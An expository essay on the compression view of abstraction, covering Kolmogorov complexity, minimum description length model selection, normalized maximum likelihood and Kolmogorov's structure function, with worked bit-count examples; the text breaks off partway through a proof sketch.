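# Abstraction as Compression: Minimum Description Length, Algorithmic Sufficient Statistics and the Separation of Structure from Noise

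## What does the compression view of abstraction claim?

Abstraction means keeping some features of a thing and leaving out the rest. A road map shows junctions but not potholes, and the word "dog" captures what dogs have in common but not how they differ. Most ways of leaving things out are useless, so a theory of abstraction has to explain which ones are useful.

The compression view defines a good abstraction using information theory, the mathematical study of how many bits (0s and 1s) it takes to describe something. Suppose we describe a body of data as briefly as possible in two parts, first the regularities and then the remaining detail needed to rebuild the data exactly. On this view, the first part is the good abstraction and the second is noise.

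Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently extended it from random sources to single objects, and in 1974 Kolmogorov proposed separating an object's structure from its noise. The compression view of abstraction is hard to state properly without a few of their concepts.

### Measuring a description in bits

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, and the *code length* of a message is the number of bits in its string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, encodes four letters by giving A the string 0, B the string 10, C the string 110 and D the string 111. No string is the beginning of another, so a receiver can decode 0111010110 as ADABC without separators. In any code with this property, the sum of 2^(−l) over all the strings, where l is a string's length,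 is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Bédard's code reaches the limit (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1), so shortening one string requires lengthening another. It therefore makes sense to give the shorter strings to the more common messages.

How well that policy can do depends on the probabilities. Suppose eight horses race, with chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for four outsiders, 1/64 each. A clerk who reports many results could number the horses and use three bits for every race. Using one bit for the favourite, then two, three and four bits for the next horses, and six for each outsider lowers the average to 2 bits a race. In general, an outcome with probability p should get a string of about log 1/p bits (logarithms here are to base 2). The resulting average, H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x), is the *entropy* of the source. No code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity has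 a lower average.

Suppose a bystander mentions whether the favourite won. Half the time this settles the result, and half the time it leaves seven horses, whose result still takes 2 bits on average to describe, so the clerk's average message shrinks from 2 bits to 1. The 1 bit saved is the *mutual information* between the remark and the result, the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the result would also save 1 bit in describing the remark.

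Entropy is of limited use because it is defined for a source with known probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that only ever emits one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate each message is. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic treatment suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that it suited a novel. His alternative depends only on the object itself. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer and then halts. Ten thousand 1s in a row have a very small K, because a short loop plus the number 10,000 (about 13 bits) prints them. The record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to 10,000, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer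 than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

### Two-part codes and sufficient statistics

A *two-part code* consists of a *model part*, which describes a model, and a *data part*, which gives the detail needed to recover the data from that model. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi uses the example of 01 repeated thirteen times. The model part is a small machine that prints copies of 01, and the data part is the number 13. Any shortest program can be read as a two-part code because, up to a constant, K(x) is the smallest value of K(T) + length(p) over all machines T and inputs p for which T prints x. The formula determines the smallest total length but not how to divide it between T and p, and many divisions can reach the same total.

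Statistics had a way of drawing such a line long before. A statistic is any function of the data, and R. A. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if it captured "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample." If a coin of unknown bias comes up 1 in two of four tosses, there are six possible orders, each with probability 1/6 whatever the bias. Once the count of ones is known, the order is therefore useless for estimating the bias, so the count is a *probabilistic sufficient statistic*. The number of ones immediately followed by another one is not sufficient. The count together with some further fact about the record is sufficient but includes unnecessary information. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic.

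A sufficient statistic keeps all the mutual information between the data and the coin's unknown bias. But Fisher's notion of sufficiency works only relative to a family of distributions fixed in advance, here the family of all biased coins. Grünwald and Vitányi ask what happens if one does not want to commit to a family, and the compression view is an attempt to do without one.

### One record of 1,000 tosses

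A record of 1,000 tosses that contains 333 ones, in no apparent order, takes 1,000 bits to write out. A shorter description first states the number of ones, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,001 possible counts, from 0 to 1,000. The receiver can then list every sequence of length 1,000 with exactly 333 ones in dictionary order, so the rest of the description is just the record's position in that list. The list has 1000!/(333! · 667!) entries, roughly 2^912.7, so the position takes about 913 bits. The total is 923 bits, a saving of 77.

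The compression view treats the count as structure and the position as noise, because for nearly all such records nobody can shorten the position. There are so few short programs that at most one in a million of the sequences with 333 ones has a description 20 bits shorter than 913. The exceptions are records with further regularity. If all 333 ones come before the 667 zeros, for example, the count is still correct but describes the structure poorly, since a program with two loops can produce the record in far fewer bits than the 923 that the count-and-position code takes.

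Two other models are always available. One allows every sequence of 1,000 bits, and the other allows only this record. The table leaves out the length of the record and a fixed decoding program, which are overhead that all three models share.

| Model | Model part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of length 1,000 | about 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Sequences with exactly 333 ones | 10 bits | 913 bits | 923 bits |
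| This record only | about 923 bits | 0 bits | 923 bits |

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, say that the model that allows everything "underfits" because it captures only the record's length. The model that allows only the record "overfits" because it captures all of the record's properties. Neither is an abstraction, since the first keeps nothing useful about the record and the second omits nothing.

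The all-sequences model's total code is 77 bits longer than the count model's, but the record-only model's is about the same length, because its model part can itself use the 923-bit description. Short total length is therefore not enough to define a good abstraction. The compression view adds a second condition, which selects the simplest model among those whose two-part code is about as short as possible. This condition favors the count model, whose model part takes 10 bits, over the record-only model, whose model part takes 923.

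An example from the same paper shows why one might want this particular remainder. Someone sending a picture of rain over a low-bandwidth channel can transmit the fact that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. Every drop will differ from the original, but the new picture will serve just as well, provided the model part contained everything that mattered. In the same way, any ordinary sequence with 333 ones could replace the original record.

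### The thesis, and a weaker claim

Vitányi states the thesis with an example from astronomy. A series of observations of heavenly bodies, x, can be written as a string pd, where p contains the laws of gravity and the parameter settings, and d contains the measurement errors. Then p is the meaningful information in x, and d is the accidental information. Vitányi considers extracting p from x the main task of statistical inference and learning theory. He traces the separation of the two kinds of information to Kolmogorov. Thomas Cover applied the term "sufficient statistic" to a model of which the data are a typical member, and Moshe Koppel, working without that statistical connection, coined "sophistication" for the size of the structured part.

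"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and some philosophers have resisted it. At a workshop for a handbook on the philosophy of information, several participants objected that algorithmic information is not *about* anything, and so is not really information. Grünwald and Vitányi partly agree, since the first billion bits of π have a definite complexity but are not about any state of the world. But if x is a long random number and y is 3x, then x supplies nearly everything needed to write down y, and "information" seems the natural word for that. This is a fair defence of the word "information" but a weaker one of "meaningful", since an abstraction is ordinarily an abstraction of something, for somebody.

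Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents and their models of the world), makes a bolder version of the claim. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) he imagines a dataset of complete low-level histories of universes, down to the position of each particle. He wants a system that maps each history to its "minimal-description-length representation; i. e., to a well-structured world-model". The contentious claim is that the shortest description of a history is also a well-structured world-model.

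He argues for it constructively, by describing a procedure that takes out any information several variables share and stores it once. If two of the stored pieces overlap, the procedure takes out the overlap and stores that once too, and so on upwards. For a toy shop's stock list, it produces one piece for what all products share, another for what toys add, and further pieces for toy cars and construction sets. A LEGO car draws on both of the last two, and each item keeps only its own particulars. The best intuitive support for the thesis is that removing repetition to save bits produces something that looks very like a hierarchy of concepts.

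The construction also has a problem, which Ruthenis acknowledges. Whether two independent random bits differ is a fact about the pair that neither bit reveals alone, and it is the sort of high-level feature that an abstraction ought to capture. But the two bits already take 2 bits to describe, and adding "they differ" as a further variable makes the description 3 bits long. A shortest description can include the feature only by dropping one of the original bits. Ruthenis calls the extra length "very majorly inconvenient". He tentatively suggests that such features tell us which kind of system we are looking at, so they belong in a larger account that covers the system's laws as well as its state. He says this idea is recent and may be confused. Until someone works it out, the example counts against simply equating the shortest description with the most useful set of concepts.

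The thesis is that if we find the shortest description of the data and divide it correctly, the first part will contain the understanding. This is stronger than the claim, which few people dispute, that understanding helps compression. For example, someone who already knew that the coin lands on 1 a third of the time could encode the 1,000 tosses in about 918 bits, five fewer than the two-part code, which has to state the count. Successful compression doesn't prove the thesis. The record-only model compresses well without separating anything, and modern versions of the minimum description length principle, a method of statistical inference that prefers the model giving the shortest total description, often use codes with no separate model part. Preferring short descriptions doesn't commit anyone to the thesis either. Grünwald and Vitányi defend the preference as an effective strategy for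 learning from data, and distinguish it sharply from the belief that the world itself is likely to have a short description.

### Language, model class, computing power and purpose

If the structured part of a description is to be *the* right abstraction, it should not depend on who writes the description. It could depend on the describer in at least four ways.

K depends on the description language. Changing the language shifts K only by a constant, but that constant can be larger than the 77 bits the count model saved, because a program that translates one general-purpose programming language into another is normally longer than that. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory is inherently asymptotic. It makes firm statements about how description length grows as strings get longer, but not about its value for a single string.

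What is treated as structure also depends on which models are permitted. Suppose only counts are allowed, and the record is 0 and 1 alternating 500 times. Stating the count takes 10 bits, and stating the record's position among those with the same count takes about 995. The total is more than the 1,000 bits needed to write the record out, so relative to this class the record has no structure worth stating, despite its regularity. If repeating patterns are allowed, the structure appears. Vitányi's treatment of his thirteen repetitions puts a count in the data part, with the noise, whereas in the coin record a count was all of the structure.

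Compression also depends on computing power. An ordinary file compressor cannot shorten the first million binary digits of π, though a short program prints them all. No program computes K(x) for every x, so anyone who wants an actual number must restrict the methods of description. Grünwald and Vitányi write that the resulting measure "can make no claims to objectivity or absoluteness."

Purpose is perhaps the hardest of the four to handle with mathematics alone. Suppose the 1,000 digits record which patients in a trial recovered. A regulator who wants the recovery rate needs only the 10 bits that give the count. A doctor who wants to know about patient 412 needs that patient's digit, which the count does not supply. A defender of the thesis can reply that the doctor is asking about a larger body of data, the record together with the patients' files. If age or dosage predicted recovery, a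 short description of both might move some of those 913 bits into the model part.

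## How does minimum description length choose a model?

K(x) is uncomputable, so a practical method of learning by compression has to restrict the descriptions it considers. *Minimum description length* (MDL) is a family of such methods. A statistician chooses classes of models in advance, such as biased coins, polynomials or, more recently, sets of features inside a neural network, then picks the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data.

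Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced the principle of *minimum message length* (MML) in 1968, without knowing about Kolmogorov complexity. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, drawing on Kolmogorov's work and on Hirotugu Akaike's earlier criterion for comparing statistical models. The two methods often give similar results, but *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) explains that their philosophies conflict. Wallace was a Bayesian. He started from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each model is before the data arrive, and looked for the two-part code with the shortest average message under that prior. Rissanen refused to assume that any distribution had generated the data. He compared a code's length with what the best model in the class would have achieved in hindsight, and tried to keep the largest possible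 excess small. MML always selects a single hypothesis, which helps when a biologist wants one evolutionary tree and could not interpret an average over several.

### A two-part code for a switching record

A record of 1,000 binary symbols might switch from one symbol to the other at 899 of its 999 steps and repeat the same symbol at the other 100. To model this record, the statistician first chooses the model classes. The fair coin has no adjustable parameters, and the class of all biased coins has one. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it, so the chain has two parameters, the probability of a switch after a 0 and the probability of a switch after a 1. A narrower class contains only the chains in which these two probabilities are equal, so it has one parameter, the rate of switching.

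Given a particular model, encoding the data is easy. If the probability of a switch is 0.9, each switch takes log 1/0.9, or 0.152 bits, and each repeat takes log 1/0.1, or 3.32 bits. The 899 switches and 100 repeats come to about 469 bits. (Arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence at once, so the individual code lengths don't have to be rounded up to whole bits.) Grünwald argues that these code lengths are the only sensible ones for the data part, because with any others the method would in some cases prefer a wrong model to the true one, however much data came in.

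Encoding the model is harder. The switching rate can be any number between 0 and 1, and most such numbers have infinitely many digits, so, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, a two-part code has to specify a finite precision. Rounding too finely lengthens the model part, and rounding too coarsely lengthens the data part. If the statistician gives the rate as 0.91 when the frequency in the record is 0.90, the data part grows by less than 1 bit. If she gives it as 0.95, the data part grows by about 30. For small errors, a rate that is off by d adds about

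n d² / (2 θ(1−θ) ln 2)

bits to the description of n symbols, where θ is the observed frequency.

If the permitted values lie a distance δ apart, there are 1/δ of them, and naming one takes log 1/δ bits. Halving δ adds one bit to the model part and cuts the rounding loss, which is proportional to nδ², to a quarter. The total length is shortest when nδ² stays constant as the data grow, so δ should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Naming a value then takes ½ log n bits plus a constant, so each quadrupling of the data justifies one more binary digit per parameter. For the switching record the best spacing is about 0.033, which leaves about 30 permitted rates. Naming one of them takes about 5 bits, and rounding adds another 0.7 on average. In the same way, k parameters take about (k/2) log n bits.

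The table leaves out the three bits or so that it takes to name the class and give the first symbol.

| Model class | Model part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Biased coins | about 5 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 1,005 bits |
| Markov chains with two switching rates | about 10 bits | about 469 bits | about 479 bits |
| Markov chains with one switching rate | about 5 bits | about 469 bits | about 474 bits |

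The biased coin makes the description longer here, just as the count did for the strictly alternating record. The chain with two rates fits slightly better than the chain with one, since an extra parameter can always match some accident of the data, but an unnecessary parameter typically saves less than 1 bit and takes 5 bits to describe. Chains with a longer memory do even worse, because each extra symbol of memory doubles the number of parameters. Grünwald notes that choosing the best fit while ignoring the model part would lead to a chain that remembers 999 symbols and gives the record probability 1.

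How much structure MDL finds depends on how much data there is. Suppose the true switching rates were 91% after a 0 and 89% after a 1. Over 1,000 symbols, the second parameter would save about 0.8 bits but take 5 to encode, so MDL would choose the one-rate model. Over 10,000 symbols, it would save about 8 bits and take under 7 to encode, so MDL would choose the two-rate model. Grünwald gives a similar example with curves. When polynomials are fitted to data from the exponential function plus noise, the degree MDL chooses keeps rising as the sample grows.

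Two-part codes also leave some freedom about where the model part ends. The coin record with 333 ones took 10 bits for the exact count and 913 for the position. Stating the coin's bias to the best precision takes only about 5 bits, including the rounding loss, and encoding the tosses with that bias takes about 918. Both codes total about 923 bits, but the first puts about twice as many bits in the model part.

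### Codes that never state the parameters

Early MDL papers used only two-part codes. These waste bits because they give the same record many descriptions, one beginning with the rate 0.90, another with 0.87, and so on, and the sender uses only the shortest. Rissanen therefore moved to one-part codes, which cover a whole class of models without selecting one. Grünwald calls the resulting theory refined MDL.

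A *Bayesian mixture* code gives each record a weighted average of its probabilities under all the permitted parameter values. This average is a sum at least as large as any one of its terms, so the code is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights. In a *prequential* code, sender and receiver both predict each symbol from the symbols already sent, and the sender encodes it with the predicted probability. Under Laplace's rule, the predicted probability of a switch after s switches in t steps is (s+1)/(t+2). The first step takes 1 bit because the prediction is 1/2. After one switch the prediction is 2/3, and in the long run it settles near 0.9. If the record began with two switches, the plain frequency s/t would give a repeat probability 0, and a repeat at the next step would take infinitely many bits. With Laplace's rule, the steps of the switching record take about 474 bits,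 the same as with the two-part code, but the sender never transmits a switching rate.

The *normalized maximum likelihood* (NML) code comes closest to Rissanen's original aim. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice. If the bias is chosen in hindsight to fit each record, 00 and 11 each have probability 1, and 01 and 10 each have probability 1/4. These probabilities add up to 5/2, but under Kraft's inequality a code's probabilities can add up to at most 1, so no code can match the best model on every record. The NML code divides each probability by 5/2, which gives 0.4 for 00 and 11 and 0.1 for 01 and 10. Every record then takes log 5/2, or about 1.3 bits, more than it would with the model that fits it best. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that any other code exceeds the best model's length by more than this on at least one record.

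This excess is the *parametric complexity* of the model class. For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40 and the parametric complexity about 5.3 bits. Grünwald interprets it as a count of the models that the data could tell apart, so a sample of 1,000 tosses can distinguish roughly 40 coins. For a well-behaved class with k parameters, the parametric complexity is approximately

(k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

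where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. The first term is the familiar half of log n per parameter. The second doesn't grow with n and depends on the form of the models, which a count of parameters misses.

A model's functional form can matter a good deal in small samples. In psychophysics, Stevens's law relates perceived brightness y to light intensity x by y = ax^b, and Fechner's law relates them by y = a ln(x+b). Both have two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law with added noise, and Stevens's law fitted 67% of them better than Fechner's law did. A penalty of half of log n per parameter is the same for both laws, so it would still select Stevens's law for those samples. Stevens's law has the larger parametric complexity, so NML corrects for its greater flexibility.

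*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that NML is intractable for most deep neural networks because it requires finding the best fit to every possible dataset, so the paper uses prequential codes instead. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also favours prequential codes for networks, where the precision chosen for the parameters in a two-part code would affect the trade-off between the two parts.

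One-part codes choose between models better than crude two-part codes do, but they lose the separation of structure from noise that the compression view of abstraction relies on. The 474 bits of a prequential description are not divided into a part that encodes the rate and a part that encodes the noise. When there are many model classes to choose from, refined MDL still encodes the choice of class explicitly. The description can therefore have a separate part for "it switches at a constant rate", but not for "90% of the time".

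Grünwald nevertheless interprets the parametric complexity as the amount of structure in the data and the remaining bits as the amount of noise. But *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes that the complexity term doesn't depend on the observed sample. By this measure, every record of 1,000 tosses contains 5.3 bits of structure, whether the coin was fair or landed on 1 every time. A two-part code with fixed precision also uses the same number of bits to describe the model for every record, but those bits identify a particular bias. Statisticians can calculate the best-fitting bias separately, but the one-part code doesn't determine how many of its digits are structure and how many are noise.

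Some later work has moved further from the idea of a description. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) mentions that Grünwald and Teemu Roos restated MDL in 2019 in terms of probabilistic modelling, without using information theory. MDL as statisticians now practise it is therefore not enough for the compression view, which needs a rule for what belongs in the model part. Kolmogorov instead took the separation of structure from noise as basic and defined the choice of model in terms of it.

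### Arbitrary codes and wrong models

The length of a hypothesis's description depends on the code, so critics often call MDL arbitrary. Grünwald accepts this for two-part codes that people design by hand, but offers a partial defence. For a wide variety of model classes, if one of the candidate models generated the data, MDL will eventually select it with any code that stays the same for all sample sizes. If the code could change with the sample size, one could give chains that remember n−1 symbols short descriptions whenever the record has length n, and overfit every time. The long-run guarantee is little help with 1,000 symbols, however. His better answer is NML, which leaves no choice of code for a finite list of classes with finite parametric complexity, and gives the same code lengths however one parameterises the models.

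Some arbitrariness remains even so. The normal distributions with an unknown mean have infinite parametric complexity, so any code for them has to favour some values of the mean over others. Someone also has to choose which classes to compare, which Grünwald illustrates with the switching model. The usual sequence of classes runs from biased coins to first-order Markov chains and upwards, and on the switching record it would lead to the chain with two rates, at 479 bits. Grünwald points out that the sequence could equally have started with the chains that have a single switching rate instead of the coins. Coins are easier to interpret, but there may be no reason to think they are more likely to be true, and on small samples the two choices can lead to different conclusions.

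He replies that every method of selecting models faces this problem, since the only alternative is to treat all hypotheses alike, which means choosing the best fit and overfitting badly. This is a reasonable defence of MDL as a statistical method, but a much weaker one of MDL as a theory of abstraction, because "two separate rates" and "one rate of change" are different ideas about the record, and which one MDL selects depends on a list that somebody drew up beforehand.

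MDL has a more serious problem when none of the candidate models generated the data. Rissanen designed it for this situation, and a code length makes sense whether or not a true distribution exists. Yet Grünwald admits that both MDL and Bayesian inference can then be bad at finding the best available approximation. He and John Langford constructed classification problems in which MDL keeps choosing an overly complex model no matter how large the sample. Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi had proposed modified versions that avoid this failure, but these no longer have a natural interpretation as codes.

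In another case, Michael Kearns and colleagues reported that MDL performed poorly in experiments, and Wallace and others responded that the problem disappears under a more reasonable coding scheme. Their response answers one objection but strengthens the other, since it means that the choice of code decided the result. Grünwald finds the situation "a bit ironic" and considers improving MDL in such cases the main challenge for the future. More than twenty years later, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* still states the (k/2) log n term for data generated by a member of the model class. An abstraction leaves things out on purpose, so it is nearly always a false model in this sense, and MDL is therefore least reliable in the case that is normal for the compression view.

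## How does Kolmogorov's structure function separate structure from noise?

In MDL, a person chooses the model classes. Kolmogorov's proposal instead allows every model that a program can list, and takes the length of the shortest such program as the length of the model part, so only the choice of universal computer is left open. Kolmogorov presented the idea at a conference in Tallinn in 1973 and to the Moscow Mathematical Society in April 1974, but his only written account is an abstract of a few sentences. Thomas Cover remembered spending "many long hours trying to understand the motivation". Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out the full theory nearly thirty years after the talks, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

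### The structure function and the sufficiency line

In this theory, a model of a string x is any finite set S of strings that contains x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints a complete list of the members and then halts. The data part is x's position in the list, which takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The *structure function* gives, for each limit α on the complexity of the model, the log-size of the smallest set within that limit that contains x:

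h_x(α) = min { log |S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

A higher limit allows more sets, so the curve never rises. It reaches 0 at about α = K(x), because a program that prints x can, with a small addition, print the list whose only member is x.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* why the program has to print the whole list and stop. If a program could keep producing members without ever indicating that the list was complete, one short program could run all programs of at most k bits in parallel and output whatever they print. It would eventually produce every string of complexity k or less, and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) of these. Any string of complexity k would then have a model that takes only about log k bits to describe and a position of about k bits within that model, so every string would count as almost pure noise.

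A two-part code is one way of describing x, so K(S) + log |S| can't be smaller than K(x), apart from a constant. The curve therefore can't fall below the *sufficiency line* K(x) − α, apart from the same constant. Where the curve meets the line, some set has a two-part code as short as the shortest description of x. The shortest program for such a set is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic*, and the one at the smallest such α is the *minimal sufficient statistic*. Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret this α as the number of bits of meaningful information in x, and the remaining h_x(α) bits as noise.

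Gács, Tromp and Vitányi prove in *Algorithmic Statistics* that a function of the data is sufficient in Fisher's sense exactly when, with high probability, it is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The algorithmic version has the advantage of applying to a single string and a single model, without requiring a family of distributions.

### Three strings of 1,000 bits

The table gives the structure functions of an all-zeros string, a random string, and an ordinary coin record with 333 ones. As before, it leaves out each string's length and the fixed decoding program.

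| Limit on the model part (α) | All zeros | Coin record | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 bits | 0 | 913 | 990 |
| 100 bits | 0 | 823 | 900 |
| 500 bits | 0 | 423 | 500 |
| 923 bits | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-zero string has a K near 0. The set that contains only this string also has a K near 0, and its log-size is 0, so the string's curve is at 0 from the start. The random string has a K near 1,000. The set of all 1,000-bit strings takes almost no bits to describe and has a log-size of 1,000, so the random string's curve starts on its sufficiency line and follows it down. The minimal sufficient statistic is almost empty for both strings, so neither has much structure to describe, although the first is completely regular and the second completely irregular.

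For the coin record, the sufficiency line starts at 923 bits and the curve starts 77 bits higher. Once the model includes the number of ones, which takes 10 bits, the curve drops to 913 and meets the line. In his abstract, Kolmogorov used the early drop to distinguish two kinds of randomness. Any string without a short description is random in a "negative" sense. A string is also random in a positive, probabilistic sense if its curve reaches the line at a small α, because it is then an ordinary member of an easily described set.

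After 10 bits, the coin record's curve falls by exactly one bit for each bit added to the model. The sender can halve the dictionary-order list of sequences with 333 ones and use one bit to state which half contains the record. Each further bit halves the list again, and after 913 halvings only the record is left. The total is 923 bits at every stage, so all these models are sufficient, but the added bits only move information about the record's position in the list from the data part to the model part. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat this as an exact account of overfitting, which begins just past the minimal sufficient statistic.

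Halving works for any set, sufficient or not. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) points out that the overall slope of the structure function is therefore −1 or steeper, and that the curve stays close to the sufficiency line after reaching it.

Models past this point are also arbitrary. For a random string of 1,000 bits, one model might fix the first 500 bits and another the last 500. Each takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 500 for the data part, but they have no information in common. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that models can't differ this way at complexity limits where allowing a slightly more complex model makes the total code much shorter. At those limits, all the models with the shortest total code contain nearly the same information, for reasons connected with which programs halt. This result is the theory's best argument that different observers would extract the same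 structure.

These results are hard to apply to the coin record because most of them hold only up to an error proportional to log n, where n is the length of the string. Log 1,000 is about 10, so the model part of the record is no larger than the margin of error, and the theory can't determine where in the first 10 or so bits the curve meets the line. Longer records don't help, because the number of bits needed to state the count also grows as log n. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the minimal sufficient statistic is typically this small for any string that comes from a simple computable distribution. The separation is precise enough to be informative only for strings whose structure takes many more than log n bits to describe.

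### Typical members and foreign information

A good model should also fit the data. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, compare two strings of 100 bits, one from a table of random digits and one all zeros. A fair coin gives both strings the same probability, 2^(−100), but it is a believable explanation only of the first, because the random string is a typical member of the set of all 100-bit strings and the all-zero string is not.

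The *randomness deficiency* of x in S measures how special x is. It is

log |S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has the list S as input. Fewer than one member in 2^c has a deficiency greater than c. In the set of all 1,000-bit strings, the random string in the table has a deficiency of about 0, the coin record 77 and the all-zero string about 1,000. If x has a small deficiency in S, then x has every easily specified property that nearly all members of S have.

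The *optimality deficiency* of S as a model for x is the number of bits by which its two-part code exceeds the shortest description:

K(S) + log |S| − K(x).

To compare the two deficiencies, consider the length of a description of the pair (x, S). One can describe x first and then S with the help of x, or S first and then x with the help of S. Both orders give the same length up to logarithmic terms, so K(x) + K(S|x) ≈ K(S) + K(x|S). After rearranging,

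optimality deficiency ≈ randomness deficiency + K(S|x).

The extra term, K(S|x), is the number of bits needed to describe the model S to someone who already has x, so it measures the information in the model that is not in the data.

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes a model that has a lot of foreign information. Let x and y be two independent random strings of 1,000 bits each, and let S be the set {x, y}. Given S, it takes one bit to say which member is x, and log |S| is also 1, so the randomness deficiency is about 0. But describing S takes about 2,000 bits, which makes the two-part code about 1,000 bits longer than K(x). A small randomness deficiency is therefore not enough to make a model good, since half of the description of S is about y, which is unrelated to x. A sufficient statistic has an optimality deficiency near 0, so its randomness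 deficiency and its foreign information must both be near 0.

### Why the shortest two-part code gives the best fit

Each deficiency gives a curve as the limit α on model complexity varies. The first curve, λ_x(α), is the length of the shortest two-part code whose model has complexity at most α. The second, β_x(α), is the smallest randomness deficiency of x in any set of complexity at most α. Up to logarithmic terms, λ_x(α) equals the structure function h_x(α) plus α. Kolmogorov introduced the idea behind the second curve at a Moscow seminar in 1981, where he asked which strings are typical members of a simple set. Semenov and colleagues report that nobody at the seminar seems to have known about his 1970s talks on the structure function, so nobody asked him how the two ideas were related.

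Gács and colleagues found half of the answer, which is that the optimality deficiency is never smaller than the randomness deficiency, apart from a constant. They left the other half as an open question, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi settled it. For every string x of length n,

β_x(α) = λ_x(α) − K(x),

up to terms of order log n in both α and the value. (A third curve, based on limits on computing time, also coincides with these.) The case of {x, y} might seem to contradict this, since it is a model with a good fit and a very long code. The theorem allows such models but implies that one can always replace them with a simpler model that fits about as well.

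To see why, let A be a model of x that takes a bits to describe and has 2^b members, and suppose that r of the a bits are foreign to x. Then x must belong to about 2^r sets that are no larger or more complex than A. If there were far fewer, someone who had x could list them and identify A by its position in the list, using fewer than r bits. There are about 2^a sets of this size and complexity in all, with about 2^(a+b) members in total, counting repetitions. So at most about 2^(a+b−r) different strings can belong to 2^r or more of the sets. Collect those strings, which include x, and divide them into new sets of 2^b members each. This gives about 2^(a−r) new sets, so it takes only about a − r bits to name the one that contains x. That set is the same size as A but lacks the r foreign bits.

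When A is {x, y}, a is 2,000, b is 1 and r is 1,000. Every 1,000-bit string belongs to about 2^1000 pairs, so all these strings are in the collection. Dividing the collection into pairs in dictionary order puts each string with a neighbour. Naming the pair that contains x takes 999 bits and selecting x from it takes 1 more, so the total is 1,000 bits, which equals K(x).

The full proof is more complicated because no algorithm can tell when it has found all the sets of a given complexity. Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore cut up the collection while it is still growing, but only when some string has appeared in twice the required number of sets, which keeps the number of new sets small.

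At every limit on complexity, then, the model with the shortest two-part code is also one of the best-fitting models available. This guarantee holds for every individual string, not just with high probability. It also holds when the process that generated the data is too complex to be among the permitted models, which is when practical MDL can fail.

However, the proof requires every set of the given complexity to be a candidate. A class such as the Markov chains lacks most of the models that the proof might construct, so the theorem doesn't fix the failures that Grünwald and Langford found. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and acknowledge that they don't transfer directly to ordinary statistical models.

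The theorem also depends on how one measures the data part. If one compresses further, by replacing log |S| with K(x|S) and minimising K(S) + K(x|S), the total does not penalise a model for missing regularities in the data, because the shortest program for x given S can exploit them anyway. Suppose the data are 1,000 zeros and the candidates are a fair coin and a coin that always lands on 0. Both coins are easy to describe, and a short program can print 1,000 zeros given either one, so the two totals are about the same. With the ordinary code for each coin, the data part takes 1,000 bits for the fair coin and 0 for the other.

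### Strings without a simple model

The curves in the table meet the sufficiency line early, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that curves can take essentially any shape. For a string of length n and complexity k, the total λ_x(α) never increases, starts at n or lower and ends at k. Any curve that meets these conditions belongs to some string, up to logarithmic terms and the number of bits needed to describe the curve.

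The first step of the proof is to find a string x of length n that has no model better than the chosen curve allows. Any better model A would have a two-part code shorter than n bits, and therefore fewer than 2^(n−K(A)) members. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(A)) over all models is at most 1, so the better models together contain fewer than 2^n strings. At least one string of length n therefore belongs to none of them, and x is the first such string in dictionary order.

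We still need to show that x has models as good as the curve allows. For each limit i, an algorithm takes the first 2^(λ(i)−i) strings it has not yet ruled out as a block. It then runs programs to find more of the forbidden models, and moves on to a new block whenever it has ruled out every string in the current one. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that it changes blocks at most 2^(i+1) times. The number of changes therefore takes about i bits to state, and this number identifies the final block, which contains x.

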